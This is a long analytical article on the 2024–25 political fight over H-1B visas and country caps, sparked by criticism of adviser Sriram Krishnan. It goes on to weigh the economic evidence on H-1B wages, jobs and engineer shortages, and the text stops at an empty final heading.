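Congress has come close to removing the caps several times. The Congressional Research Service's *Numerical Limits on Employment-Based Immigration* (2011) records that the House passed a bill to remove them, H.R. 3012, on 29 November 2011. The Senate never voted on it. In 2013 the Senate passed a much broader immigration bill that would have cleared most of the backlog over seven years, but the House did not take it up.

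The best chance to remove the caps came in 2019, when Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat from California, introduced the Fairness for High-Skilled Immigrants Act, H.R. 1044. The House passed it on 10 July by 365 votes to 65. Mike Lee, a Republican from Utah, sponsored the Senate version, S. 386, which the Senate passed without a recorded vote in December 2020, after more than a year of negotiation over amendments. The two chambers had approved different texts, and the Congress ended in January 2021 before they agreed on one. Krishnan was therefore proposing a mainstream idea that large numbers of Republicans had voted for five years earlier.

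A later version, the EAGLE Act, also reserved places for nurses. House leaders planned a vote on it in December 2022 but called it off. Earlier that year the House had tried to increase the number of green cards instead, by exempting from the limits people with science and technology doctorates and some with master's degrees. Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, kept the exemption out of the final CHIPS and Science Act, according to the National Foundation for American Policy. The RAISE Act, a 2017 Senate bill favored by restrictionists, would have shortened the queue by cancelling almost all the petitions in it.

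No bill to remove the caps had become law by December 2026, and the State Department was still publishing separate cut-off dates for India. Any bill still pending will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

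## How did criticism of one adviser become a fight over H-1B visas?

By Christmas Day the argument had moved from country caps to H-1B visas, and a day later people were arguing about whether Americans were good enough for the jobs. Krishnan declined to comment to The Washington Post, according to the newspaper's report, which IBJ republished as *Musk, Trump at odds with some on right over H-1B visas*. No public reply by him to the attacks has turned up.

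### The first posts, 22 to 25 December

The quarrel began before Loomer made it famous. Axios' *Trump sides with Musk in H-1B fight* (2024) dates the first anti-immigration and anti-Indian abuse of Krishnan to Sunday 22 December, the day before her post. Schwartz (2025), in *An ugly debate over immigration reveals cracks in the fragile Trump coalition*, also names "alt-right meme accounts" among those who began it. According to NBC Bay Area's *Elon Musk, Vivek Ramaswamy expose rift with MAGA loyalists*, the hostility came first and then drew attention to Krishnan's remarks on green cards. That is probably true of many of the attackers, though Rufus had complained about both Krishnan's views and his origins on the first day.

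Bannon told Axios that he had helped set off the debate with a post on the social network Gettr earlier in December about how little support Black and Hispanic Americans got in the technology industry. His claim is hard to check, but it would help explain why restrictionists took up the subject of hiring so quickly.

On 23 December, Loomer gave the hostility a policy argument by attaching Krishnan's November post. On Christmas Eve, an Indian immigrant called her opposition to skilled immigration "fundamentally anti-American". The Independent's *Should MAGA stay home in 2026?* reports that Loomer replied that white Europeans had built the country, not "third world invaders from India". TheWrap prints a longer version in which she adds, "I voted for a reduction in H-1B visas." If both passages come from the same reply, Loomer had shifted her focus from green cards to H-1B visas before Musk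 mentioned a shortage of engineers.

By 25 December Sacks had corrected her on the country caps and on Krishnan's politics, and was complaining that the attacks had become "crude". When an X user asked whether anyone had voted "for this Indian to run America", Sacks answered that Krishnan was not running America, only advising on AI. Khanna replied to the same post, calling the critics "fools" and asking why they did not object to Musk, who was born in South Africa, or to Jensen Huang, the Taiwanese-born head of the chip company Nvidia. He wrote that talented people wanting to come to the United States instead of China was "American exceptionalism".

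### Why the argument moved to a different visa

New Lines Magazine says the focus shifted to the H-1B as soon as Loomer's post caught on. But some users brought up the H-1B early on. *What's the row over Trump's AI adviser Sriram Krishnan's immigration views?* quotes one hostile user who wrote that companies were already abusing H-1Bs "at scale" and another who called expanding the programme Krishnan's "pet issue". The user who hoped that Krishnan's influence would not "spill into immigration policy" thought a bigger H-1B programme would do as much damage as NAFTA, the 1994 trade agreement with Canada and Mexico.

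Some of this was error, such as the reports that Krishnan had campaigned for more H-1B visas. UnHerd (2024) reported that he had announced that he wanted to lift the annual limit, and TheWrap reported that people believed he wanted this. No such announcement is known.

But the error spread easily because the H-1B was much easier to criticise. Removing the country caps would mostly decide which foreigners wait longest for a green card, and someone worried about American jobs has little reason to care if an engineer from Chennai or a nurse from Manila comes first. With the H-1B, critics could point to Americans who had lost out. Hetzner (2024), in *Trump’s MAGA base is turning on Elon Musk*, recalls a lawsuit from almost a decade earlier claiming that Disney had made American employees train their immigrant replacements. Trump himself had attacked the programme in 2016. Restrictionists already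 had arguments against the H-1B, but most had probably never thought about country caps.

The two subjects are also connected because so many Indians in the green card queue hold H-1B visas. Loomer wrote that "Today's H1B's super-genius engineer is tomorrow's chain migration superspreader" and would bring in "100 welfare dependent family members". That number is unrealistic. An H-1B worker can bring a spouse and children under 21, and can sponsor parents or siblings only after becoming a citizen, which for most Indians now joining the queue is decades away if it happens at all. Still, faster green cards would let them become citizens sooner, so the link she drew between Krishnan's post and the visa was real.

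In the same post, which Jayaraman reproduces, Loomer argued that "remote work and AI agents" had removed any need for more Indian programmers. The point about remote work weakens her defense of American jobs, because a company that can employ a programmer just as well in Bangalore as in California does not have to hire an American when that programmer is kept out of California.

### Musk's shortage of engineers

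On 25 December Amjad Masad, head of the software company Replit, asked on X whether there were "actual instances" of qualified Americans who could not get technology jobs because foreigners had taken all of them. Musk replied that there was a "permanent shortage of excellent engineering talent" and called it "the fundamental limiting factor in Silicon Valley". Know Your Meme's *Elon Musk H-1B Visa Controversy* has the fullest record of what followed. Mario Nawfal, who runs a large news account, wrote that the American semiconductor industry alone would need more than 160,000 engineers by 2032. Musk answered that the country needed "double that number yesterday" and that too few people in the United States were both "super talented" and "super motivated".

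Musk compared the country to a sports team that wants to win a championship. Such a team, he argued, recruits the best players wherever they come from, and their success helps their teammates. When another user asked why 330 million Americans could not supply the players, Musk replied that he had the situation "upside-down and backwards". Musk wrote that his companies preferred to hire Americans because getting a work visa was "incredibly painful and slow". But he said the mental differences between people were "FAR bigger than the physical differences" visible on a basketball court.

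The next day he specified that he wanted the "top ~0.1% of engineering talent", and compared them to Nikola Jokić and Victor Wembanyama, a Serbian and a Frenchman who star for American basketball teams made up mostly of Americans. In another post he accused his opponents of a "fixed pie" fallacy, the belief that the number of jobs is fixed. He argued that an exceptional engineer makes the company grow and so creates work for Americans.

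The basketball comparison is flawed because a team has a fixed number of places. Every foreign star takes one that an American could have had, which is what the restrictionists feared. Musk's numbers do not fit together either. If he had wanted 320,000 engineers, twice Nawfal's figure, from the top 0.1%, there would have to be 320 million engineers to choose from. His two posts do not strictly contradict each other, because he did not say how many engineers should come from abroad. But one describes a small elite and the other a large workforce, and the H-1B, whose lottery ignored pay, looked much more like a programme for recruiting a large workforce.

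### Ramaswamy on mediocrity

Ramaswamy joined in on Thursday 26 December with a long post on X that tried to explain why the best technology companies "often hire foreign-born & first-generation engineers over 'native' Americans". He called the idea that Americans were less intelligent "lazy & wrong" and blamed culture instead. "Our American culture has venerated mediocrity over excellence for way too long," he wrote, adding that this went back at least to the 1990s and began in childhood.

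His argument was mainly about whom children learn to admire. He said that a country that admires "the prom queen over the math olympiad champ", or the school athlete over the pupil with the best grades, will not produce the best engineers. As evidence, he cited the 1990s sitcoms *Saved by the Bell* and *Family Matters*, complaining that viewers were supposed to prefer the popular boys to the clever, awkward ones, Screech and Steve Urkel. The New Republic's *Steve Bannon Joins War Against Elon Musk as MAGA Implodes* quotes his advice to parents, which included more maths tutoring and weekend science competitions, and fewer sleepovers and Saturday morning cartoons.

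Ramaswamy also warned that "normalcy" would not be enough to compete with China. Washington Examiner's *Vivek Ramaswamy claims American culture has championed ‘mediocrity over excellence’* (2024) reports that he was hopeful Trump's election could bring a "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite of 1957 that frightened the United States into spending more on science and education. He concluded that this would take work, "rather than wallowing in victimhood" and wishing or legislating different hiring practices into existence.

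Ramaswamy's post was harder for people who had ignored Krishnan to ignore, because it criticised how Americans had grown up and were raising their children, while Krishnan had written one sentence about a rule that most Americans have never heard of. Restrictionists held that companies passed over good American engineers to save money, but Ramaswamy told those engineers that they or their parents were the reason, and that complaining was self-pity. The radio host John Cardillo called the post "one of the most offensive things I've read", according to Salon's *Somebody got stuffed in a locker*.

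Ramaswamy's role at DOGE made the backlash worse. Fox News columnist David Marcus objected that Musk and Ramaswamy were both saying that "native born Americans just aren't good enough", which he thought no government official should say. Mediaite's *Vivek Ramaswamy Hammered By Right Over Screed Declaring Americans Mediocre* quotes Auron MacIntyre of the conservative outlet The Blaze: "Turns out the 'waste' that DOGE wanted to cut from America was Americans."

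Some critics made calmer objections to Ramaswamy's account of history. Mike Cernovich, a right-wing commentator, wrote that the generation before Woodstock had gone to the moon, and asked why everyone wanted to come to America if its culture was so poor. Others noted that many people in the space programme had been jocks. Ramaswamy could have answered that he was talking about the 1990s onwards, but he had offered little evidence of a decline beyond sitcom plots.

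Even if Ramaswamy was right about culture, it does not follow that the country should admit more foreign workers. "First-generation" often means the American-born children of immigrants, like Ramaswamy himself, who need no visa. The passages in The New Republic do not mention the H-1B. As a presidential candidate in September 2023, he had called the programme "indentured servitude" and promised to "gut" it, replacing the lottery with selection on merit. Cernovich shared an old article about this on 26 December, and Ramaswamy reposted it and stood by what he had said. On policy, he was therefore closer to many of his critics than to defenders of the existing visa.

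Several accounts treat Ramaswamy's post as the turning point. Axios called the attacks on Krishnan a "warmup" for the outrage over Ramaswamy, and a year later its *5 turning points that explain MAGA's civil war* (2025) listed the "mediocrity" row first. For *Anti-Indian Hate on X* (2025), Udupa, Chopra and colleagues collected 128 widely viewed anti-Indian posts from 22 December to 2 January, the vast majority of them from 27 to 31 December. They chose the posts by hand for a study of hateful content, so the dates do not measure how the whole argument grew. Musk's angriest posts also fell in those few days. Still, the timing suggests that the appointment alone would have caused a much smaller row.

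### Haley, Gaetz and Bannon answer

Nikki Haley, Trump's former ambassador to the United Nations, replied to Ramaswamy the same day. Like him, she is a child of Indian immigrants and had run for the 2024 Republican nomination. "There is nothing wrong with American workers or American culture," she wrote, adding that the country should be "prioritizing in Americans, not foreign workers". User Mag's *A MAGA civil war is breaking out* reports that on Friday she told the technology industry to "invest in our education system" if it needed workers. The posts quoted in IBJ's article do not mention Krishnan, so the article goes too far in describing her as championing Loomer's position. Haley and Ramaswamy both wanted Americans to be better educated, but they disagreed about whether Americans were at fault and whom companies should hire in the meantime.

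Others focused on how the visa affects workers. "American workers can leave a company. Imported H-1B workers can't," wrote the columnist Ann Coulter, who said the industry wanted "indentured servants". She overstated the problem, since H-1B workers can change employers, but they do depend on the companies that hire them. Nicole Shanahan, Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s former running mate and the ex-wife of a Google founder, called the companies' use of cheap labour "predatory" and wanted stricter rules like Singapore's. Cernovich said visa fraud was "rampant", according to The Post Millennial. Workers' dependence on their employers is also a reason to give them green cards sooner, but restrictionists preferred to admit fewer H-1B workers.

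Matt Gaetz, a former Republican congressman from Florida, wrote that Trump's supporters had welcomed "the tech bros" when they came over because of schools and the economy, but "We did not ask them to engineer an immigration policy." A Republican Senate aide similarly told the Washington Examiner that Musk and Ramaswamy should stop discussing immigration on social media, because Musk already seemed to be "calling the shots" after the fight over government spending.

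Bannon brought these complaints together on his *War Room* programme on 27 December. "If we are going to have a throwdown, let's have it now," he said. He described the H-1B as "a scam by the oligarchs in Silicon Valley" to take jobs from citizens, give them to "indentured servants" and pay less. The Independent's *‘We’re going to rip your face off’ in visa fight* (2025) reports that by 31 December he was calling the technology investors "recent converts" and telling Musk to "sit back and study" the movement before lecturing it. Bannon thought people who had joined Trump in 2024 should have less say than those who had been with him since 2016, an objection that would apply even if Musk were right about engineers.

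Loomer focused more on money. She accused Musk of having "bought his way into MAGA" and questioned whether DOGE would cut spending or redirect it to "the pet projects of tech billionaires". The Daily Beast's *Loomer Slams ‘Welfare Queen’ Musk in Surging MAGA Civil War* reports that on 30 December she called the technology executives "welfare queens" because their companies took government money. Musk had given heavily to Trump's campaign and did business with the government, so it was fair to raise the conflict of interest, though it does not show whether his claim about engineers was true.

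Loomer also raised the threat of Trump's supporters sitting out the next congressional elections, asking, "Should MAGA stay home in 2026?" She presented this as a question she would have to answer when voters put it to her, and did not tell anyone to stay home. She wanted Trump's team to say whether its priority was the base or Khanna, whom she described as an anti-Trump Democrat who took donations from "tech bros" and had voted to impeach Trump. Activists had few other ways to put pressure on a president-elect who could not run again, but the threat was a strange one because Khanna's party would have gained if Trump's supporters had stayed home.

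Shaun Maguire, a venture capitalist who defended Krishnan, tried to reconcile the two sides. He wrote that the technology industry should "also hear MAGA's points", and that immigrants should share American values and assimilate as well as have skills, but his appeal did not gain wide support.

### Musk goes to war, then asks for reform

Musk spent Thursday night and Friday arguing with his critics, some of whom said he had taken away their verification badges. On Friday afternoon he called people who kept attacking immigration and the technology industry "contemptible fools". He later said he had meant "hateful, unrepentant racists", and that they would ruin the Republican Party unless it removed them.

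Just before midnight on 27 December, Musk replied to a post taunting him about H-1Bs. He wrote that the visa was the reason he and many of the people who had built SpaceX, Tesla and "hundreds of other companies" were in America. He told the other user to "take a big step back" and "FUCK YOURSELF in the face", and promised to "go to war on this issue". According to Know Your Meme, the obscenity may be a quotation from the 2008 comedy *Tropic Thunder*. Few of Musk's opponents took it as a joke, whether or not he meant it as one. Bannon read the post out on his programme the next day and called Musk a "manchild", according to Mediaite's *Bannon Calls H1B Support a Dark ‘Contempt’ of Americans*. Hours later, Trump told the New York Post that he had always liked the visas.

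On 29 December, with Trump apparently on his side, Musk softened his position. In a post reproduced in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump sides with tech advisors over dispute about skilled immigrant visas*, he wrote that the H-1B program could be "easily fixed" by raising the minimum salary "significantly" and adding a yearly cost for each visa, making it "materially more expensive to hire from overseas than domestically". He added, "I've been very clear that the program is broken and needs major reform."

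He had not made this view clear that week. None of his posts that the press quoted from 25 to 28 December called the programme broken. The one fault he mentioned, that getting a visa was slow and painful, is an employer's complaint and suggests making the programme easier to use. He may well have held the view earlier, and higher pay does suit his argument about the top 0.1%, because a company will pay extra for a star but not for an ordinary programmer. Still, someone following the row would have had good reason to think he was defending the H-1B as it stood.

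Musk also gave no figures for his proposal. Because the H-1B has no single minimum salary to raise, he could have meant a higher going wage for each job or a single new minimum for everyone. He didn't say whether the government should issue fewer visas. Bannon nevertheless announced that Musk had "folded", according to The Independent's *Steve Bannon says there’s no MAGA ‘civil war’*. On 30 December Bannon hardened his own position, calling for "reparations" to Americans who had lost out to H-1B workers and for the deportation of those workers, The Daily Beast's *Steve Bannon Escalates MAGA Civil War With Call for ‘Reparations’* reports.

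### Khanna, Sanders and the left

Democrats and their allies also disagreed with one another. Khanna told The Washington Post that he was glad about Krishnan's appointment and that immigrants like Krishnan, Musk and Huang had "fueled our economic and technology preeminence", though he also wanted to reform the H-1B.

Bernie Sanders, the left-wing independent senator from Vermont, criticised the visa in a statement of 2 January 2025, *WE NEED MAJOR REFORMS IN THE H-1B PROGRAM*. He wrote that the programme's main function was to replace good American jobs with "low-wage indentured servants from abroad". Coulter and Bannon had used nearly the same words, as had Ramaswamy in 2023. Sanders said that the 30 companies using the programme most had laid off at least 85,000 Americans in 2022 and 2023 while hiring more than 34,000 new H-1B workers.

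He also disputed the claim about the top 0.1%. If the visas were for the very best, he asked, why had Tesla used them for associate accountants on as little as $58,000 a year and associate mechanical engineers on $70,000? This is a good reply to Musk because it concerns his own company. The examples show that Tesla used the visa for more ordinary jobs, but they don't rule out that it also employed exceptional engineers on H-1B visas.

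Sanders proposed a much higher minimum wage for H-1B workers and higher fees for large employers to fund training for Americans. He said it should "never be cheaper" to hire a guest worker than an American. Four days earlier, Musk had asked for a higher minimum salary and an extra charge for almost the same reason. Sanders also wanted to make it easy for H-1B workers to change jobs and to require companies to recruit Americans first, neither of which Musk had mentioned. Although their proposals overlapped, the two men still disagreed about whether the country was short of engineers.

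Schwartz thought many Trump supporters might agree with Sanders. Sanders appalled some on the left for that reason. Migrant Insider headlined its article *Bernie Sanders Slams H1B Visas in Anti-Immigrant Screed*.

### Bannon before the inauguration

By mid-January the argument had become more personal and centred on Musk. Bannon said that Musk's "sole objective is to become a trillionaire" and that he was turning wealth into power, according to Fortune (2025). *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win* (Inskeep, 2025) is an edited version of an interview Bannon gave to National Public Radio on 17 January, three days before the inauguration. Asked whether the dispute was about more than visas, he called it "a fundamental chasm". He said he had joined in because Musk had insulted Americans and called the movement racist. As evidence of the insult, he cited a slur about Americans' intelligence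 that Musk had endorsed in someone else's post.

Bannon then gave a reason for opposing skilled immigration that had hardly come up in December. He said that taking the world's cleverest people was "an imperialist attitude" because their own countries needed them. Economists call this loss of skilled people brain drain, and it is more often a concern of the left. Bannon still gave Musk credit for his money, his social network and DOGE, which Bannon thought was the best chance of shrinking the government.

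Bannon admitted that Trump "adamantly disagrees with me on this". Trump had talked of giving every graduate a green card with their diploma, while Bannon wanted to give foreign graduates an exit visa and a month to leave. When Inskeep suggested that Trump had listened to the oligarchs, Bannon answered, "Let's see how that plays out."

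## What does the evidence say about H-1B workers, wages and jobs?

The evidence best supports the restrictionists on outsourcing firms and the tech allies on large American technology companies. About three-quarters of new H-1B workers go to employers outside the 25 largest, and economists still disagree about the effects of hiring many of those workers.

### Who holds the visas

The typical new H-1B worker is an Indian man of about 31 who works with software. The Hoover Institution's *Who wins the H-1B lottery?* analyses government records of 363,024 approved petitions from the lotteries for fiscal years 2021 to 2024. About half of these workers had studied computing, and another 21% had studied some other branch of engineering. About 58% had at least a master's degree, compared with 14% of US-born Americans. People born in India accounted for 67% of the petitions that employers filed after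 the lottery. This is slightly below their share of all approvals, probably because Indians waiting for green cards keep renewing their visas.

Most H-1B workers with a master's degree (72%) were already in the United States as students, while most of those with only a bachelor's degree (74%) came from abroad.

The Harvard economist Borjas (2026), in *The H-1B Wage Gap, Visa Fees, and Employer Demand*, counted 46,169 firms that hired at least one worker through the same four lotteries. The median firm hired one. The biggest users of the visa include Amazon, Google and Meta, as well as outsourcing firms such as Infosys, Tata Consultancy Services and Wipro. The outsourcing firms do computing work for other companies, some of it in India and some with staff placed in the clients' American offices.

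H-1B workers had median pay of $120,000 in 2024, compared with $67,000 for workers born in the United States, according to He and Ozimek of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank that favours reforming the visa. But restrictionists were making a narrower claim, that companies pay H-1B workers less than they would pay an American for the same work.

### How the government sets the prevailing wage

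The main legal safeguard against this is the "prevailing wage", or local going rate. The Labor Department uses a survey of pay in each occupation and area to set it at four levels. Level I, for beginners, is the 17th percentile, so about 83% of people doing that job locally earn more. Level II is the 34th percentile, Level III the 50th and Level IV the 67th. In Phoenix, for example, Level III for an operations research analyst was recently $87,027 and Level IV was $101,231.

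Critics object that two of the four wage levels are below the local median, though this need not be unfair, since beginners normally earn less than the median. But the survey does not record anyone's education or experience, so the department is guessing that a beginner earns the 17th percentile wage. The Institute for Progress' *A Prescription for Fixing the Prevailing Wage System* (2026) explains that the system has a second weakness because the level depends on how the employer describes the job. A company can describe a post as suitable for a beginner and then fill it with someone who has ten years' experience.

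The Department of Labor rarely denies labor condition applications. In fiscal 2025 it certified 561,505 and denied 3,921, according to its *LCA (H-1B, H-1B1, and E-3) Temporary Specialty Occupations Program*, which also covers two smaller visas. David Bier of the Cato Institute has argued that every H-1B employer offers at least the prevailing wage. This correctly describes the legal requirement, but it doesn't show whether the required wage matches what similar Americans earn.

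In March 2026 the Labor Department proposed raising the four H-1B wage levels to the 34th, 52nd, 70th and 88th percentiles. That would raise the average Level I minimum from $73,279 to $97,746, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *DOL Proposes Rule to Increase Wage Levels for H-1B Visa*.

Higher percentiles would still exclude some workers who are paid more than comparable Americans and admit some who are paid less. The Institute for Progress compares two petitions from fiscal 2024, both at Level II. The chip company Nvidia offered a 31-year-old with a doctorate $225,000 to work as a computer research scientist in Santa Clara, California, about $22,600 more than the median for an American with the same qualifications. The outsourcing firm Cognizant offered a 39-year-old with a master's degree $74,443 to work as a computer systems engineer in College Station, Texas, about $13,400 less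 than the median for a comparable American. The proposed minimum would have blocked the Nvidia scientist and admitted the Cognizant engineer.

The institute prefers another method the department is considering, which would set the minimum at the median wage for Americans with the same education and experience in the same job and area. It says this method would classify every petition correctly, but only because it defines a correct decision as one that applies this same test.

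### Do H-1B workers earn less than similar Americans?

In early 2026, economists using the same petition records estimated everything from a wage penalty of about 15% for H-1B workers to a premium of about 6%.

Borjas compared new H-1B workers with American-born graduates aged 21 to 50 in full-time private jobs, whose pay came from a large Census Bureau survey. Before any adjustment, the H-1B workers earned about 4% more, but they tend to work in expensive cities and well-paid occupations. When he compared people of the same age, sex and education in the same occupation, industry and metropolitan area, the H-1B workers earned 15.5% less. He also estimated that the gap would be 12.6% if the Americans were new to their jobs too.

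He and Ozimek had found serious problems in the first version of Borjas's paper, which put the gap at 16%. It compared H-1B salaries from several years with American pay from 2023 alone, in a period of high inflation. It also matched H-1B workers' offices with the neighbourhoods where Americans lived, although many software engineers commute from somewhere cheaper or more expensive. After correcting these and other problems, they estimated a gap of 5.1%. Clemens (2026), in *Immigrant-Native Wage Gaps and Immigration Tariffs*, made similar criticisms and added that Borjas had filled in missing education levels for many workers without saying so. Clemens also pointed out that Borjas had worked at the White House while it was preparing the $100,000 payment that his paper appeared to justify.

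| Estimate | H-1B pay compared with similar Americans |
|---|---|
| Borjas, revised paper | 15.5% lower |
| Borjas, allowing for time in the job | 12.6% lower |
| He and Ozimek | 5.1% lower |
| Clemens, H-1B base salary against Americans' total pay | 1.2% lower |
| Clemens, base salary against base salary | About 6% higher |
| Institute for Progress, firms that depend on H-1B workers (median) | 9.9% lower |
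| Institute for Progress, other firms (median) | 2.8% higher |

In the revised paper, Borjas used data on metropolitan areas and several years of American pay, and still found a large gap. Leaving out workers with no recorded education made the gap slightly larger. So the mistakes his critics found in the first version cannot fully explain the gap.

One remaining disagreement is over which year to assign to H-1B salaries. Employers who won visas for fiscal 2024 mostly offered the salaries in 2023 and paid them in 2024. Ozimek and He compare these salaries with American pay in 2023, while Borjas treats them as 2024 dollars. Prices rose by almost 5% a year in this period, so the choice of year affects the comparison.

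The other disagreement is about what counts as pay. The H-1B petitions record base salary, but the census survey includes bonuses, company shares that count as wages, and income from second jobs. Clemens estimates that these add more than 7% to the base salaries of comparable Americans. Borjas found that second jobs made little difference, but that finding does not cover bonuses and shares, which are common in technology. If Clemens is right about the 7% and Borjas about everything else, the penalty would be about 6%, close to He and Ozimek's figure. I would not put much weight on a more exact number. The gap disappeared when Borjas used a different government survey, although he argues that this survey misses a good deal of Americans' wage income.

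Pay relative to Americans also differed greatly by age. He and Ozimek found that H-1B workers aged 22 and 23 earned over 20% more than Americans of the same age, and that H-1B workers earned less only from around age 34. Two-thirds of lottery winners were 33 or younger, and most of these had come from student visas. Older winners were more likely to arrive from abroad and work for large outsourcing firms.

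### Outsourcing firms and everyone else

The studies agree most closely on outsourcing firms. Borjas found average H-1B salaries of about $97,000 at Infosys and Tata, compared with about $170,000 at Meta and Apple. After his adjustments, H-1B workers at Wipro and Tech Mahindra earned over 35% less than similar Americans. The bonus problem is unlikely to explain a gap that large. H-1B workers at Google, IBM and Tesla earned about the same as similar Americans, and those at Amazon and Meta earned considerably more. Sanders was right that Tesla used the visa for some ordinary jobs, but on average the company does not seem to underpay its H-1B workers.

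The evidence on smaller employers is less clear. Borjas found a wage penalty of 18% at firms outside the 25 biggest users, and nearly 20% at firms that hired only one H-1B worker. He concluded that low pay was not just an outsourcing problem. The Institute for Progress instead grouped employers by whether H-1B workers made up a significant share of their workforce, and found a small wage premium at those where they did not. Many small firms are in that group, so the two results are hard to reconcile.

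The institute's best-known finding is that 53.6% of new H-1B workers earn less than the median for comparable Americans. That is only slightly above the 50% expected for a group with ordinary pay. The figure is 67% at firms that depend on H-1B workers, which is much stronger evidence of a problem. At other firms it is 46.3%, slightly better than expected.

H-1B workers' pay may be low partly because they find it hard to leave their employers. Borjas calculates that about 9.4% of them changed employer in fiscal 2024, while 20% to 25% of comparable Americans leave a job in a year. H-1B workers have less bargaining power, but "indentured servants" is too strong a phrase, since more than 60,000 of them changed jobs in one year.

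Low pay for H-1B workers does not prove that hiring them lowers their American colleagues' pay. In a study of accounting-firm payrolls cited by Clemens, Bourveau and colleagues found that new H-1B workers started on roughly 10% less than Americans in the same office and position, but they found no sign that hiring them had reduced the Americans' pay.

### What happens to firms that win the lottery?

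Firms that hire H-1B workers grow faster and patent more than other firms, but they might have done so anyway. The visa lottery helps researchers test this. If two similar firms apply and only one wins, the lottery result is the only systematic difference between them, so any later difference in hiring is probably due to the visa.

Doran, Gelber and Isen (2021), in *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms*, measured firms' luck in the H-1B lottery. If a firm entered four workers in a draw where half the entries won, it could expect two visas, so getting three counted as one "chance win". The researchers linked chance wins to tax records for 2,750 firms in the lotteries for fiscal 2006 and 2007. In the year after the draw, each extra visa reduced the number of other workers at a firm by about 1.5. The result was clearest for firms with 30 or fewer employees. The researchers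 found no clear increase in patents, but some evidence of higher profits and lower payroll costs per employee.

This is the best evidence for the restrictionists' claim about displacement. The figure of 1.5 counts workers whom the firm would otherwise have employed, some of whom could have been foreigners on other visas, so it does not mean that 1.5 Americans lost their jobs for each visa.

Mahajan, Morales and colleagues (2025) found a much more favourable result in *The Impact of Immigration on Firms and Workers*. They studied the lottery of April 2007, when employers filed 123,480 applications in two days for 65,000 places, and matched about 20,000 firms to census records. Each lottery win increased a firm's total employment by 0.83 workers, and the effect lasted at least five years. Firms that won all their applications were also 2.5 percentage points more likely to survive than firms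 that lost them all.

Most of the additional workers did not have degrees. The number of American-born graduates rose by 0.1 per win, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. These results support the claim that foreign workers help companies grow, but by less than technology executives have suggested. In 2008 Bill Gates told Congress that Microsoft added four employees on average for every H-1B worker it hired.

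At the winning firms, young American-born graduates who had been there for some time saw their wages fall by 5% and became more likely to leave. Wages rose by 4% to 5% for young graduates who had joined recently and by 3% for workers without degrees.

The two studies' results are closer than their headline numbers, because Doran and colleagues exclude the H-1B worker from their count, while Mahajan and colleagues include everyone. Subtracting that worker from the second study's 0.83 leaves a reduction of 0.17 other employees per visa, which is still far smaller than the first study's 1.5.

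The samples may explain some of the remaining difference. Doran and colleagues could use only the applications that arrived on the last day before the places ran out. Mahajan and colleagues covered nearly everyone who applied in 2007, but they had to infer who had lost from earlier paperwork because the government had not kept those records. Doran and colleagues tried something similar for the same lottery, found a loss of about 0.7 other workers, and warned that the method might be unreliable. I trust Mahajan and colleagues' result more because they also checked it against the 2020 lotteries, for which they had complete records, and again found that winning firms grew without any significant loss of American workers.

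Neither study can settle what happens outside the firm that sponsors the visa, which matters a great deal for outsourcing. When Disney allegedly made its American staff train their replacements, the replacements worked for a contractor. A lottery study would show the contractor growing but would miss any jobs lost at Disney.

Economists try to include such effects by studying the whole economy, but the results depend more on their assumptions. Doran and colleagues cite a simulation by Bound and colleagues in which hiring foreign computer scientists lowered the pay and employment of American ones but raised total employment and output, so both sides could cite it accurately. Borjas describes work on innovation by Kerr and Lincoln showing that patents increased in cities with many H-1B workers when Congress raised the limit. But H-1B workers choose cities that are already doing well, and later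 studies based on lotteries have given conflicting results.

### What happens when the government refuses?

A company that cannot bring an engineer to the United States may hire one elsewhere. The economist Britta Glennon studied what American multinationals did after the annual limit on H-1B visas fell sharply in 2004. NBER's *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020) summarises her finding that companies heavily dependent on skilled foreign workers increased employment at their foreign affiliates by 27% more than companies that depended on them less.

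This supports Musk's warning that people whom America turns away will work elsewhere, although in these cases they often worked for the same American company. It is less relevant to small employers, which usually have no foreign offices. Only 11% of the firms in the lotteries that Doran and colleagues studied were multinationals. But multinationals do about 80% of business research and development in the United States, so the jobs they move may be unusually valuable.

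Keeping foreign workers out also doesn't necessarily create work for Americans. Trump blocked new H-1B workers from entering during the pandemic. NFAP's *H-1B Petitions and Denial Rates For FY 2025* (2025) refers to an earlier analysis by the foundation that found no resulting gain in opportunities for American workers. The pandemic was an unusual time to test this, and the foundation favours more skilled immigration, so I would treat the finding as suggestive.

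### Is there a shortage of engineers?

Employers want more H-1B workers than they can get. They entered about 442,000 people in the lottery for fiscal 2025, and the government turned away more than 300,000. This demand does not show that Americans are unavailable. As Borjas points out, employers may want these workers because they cost less, are more productive, or both.

A severe shortage should push up pay. He and Ozimek report that wages in software occupations rose by 18.7% between 2020 and 2023, while prices rose by 15.1%, so wages grew by about 3% after inflation. Restrictionists could answer that foreign workers had held wages down, but even so, these figures show little sign of Musk's "permanent shortage".

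The Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative think tank, cites the researcher Ron Hira, who found that decades of studies had shown no widespread or lasting shortage of science and engineering workers. It adds that 72% of Americans with degrees in these subjects work in other fields, though it accepts that some of them left for better pay. A biology graduate who works in a bank is also unlikely to have the skills that a company needs in a chip designer.

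Shortages can still exist in particular places and specialities. *Mobile Foreigners* (2026) examines the period after 2022, when higher interest rates discouraged many American homeowners from moving and giving up a low-rate mortgage. Employers sponsored more H-1B workers in the areas that would normally have attracted those people, especially in fast-growing occupations, which looks like a real local shortage. But the response was weaker in the areas with the most technology jobs, where Musk said the problem was worst.

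### AI researchers and founders

The tech allies' argument is much stronger for AI research than for ordinary programming. MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, examined researchers who had papers accepted at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among those working at American institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Country of first degree is only a rough guide to birthplace, but the figures suggest that most of these researchers came from abroad.

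Immigrants have also started many of the leading AI companies. In 2023 the National Foundation for American Policy found that 28 of 43 top American AI companies had at least one immigrant founder. The figure does not show how many of the 28 would exist without their immigrant founders, most of whom had co-founders. Neither count is recent by the standards of AI.

These people did not necessarily need an H-1B. Many arrived as students, some founders came as children, and Krishnan came on an L-1. Someone in Musk's top 0.1% might also qualify for the O-1, a visa for people of "extraordinary ability" that has no annual limit. A gifted 25-year-old who has not yet published much might not qualify, and the H-1B is often their practical way to stay after university. Until 2026, whether they could get one depended on a random draw.

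### Which claims hold, and for which employers?

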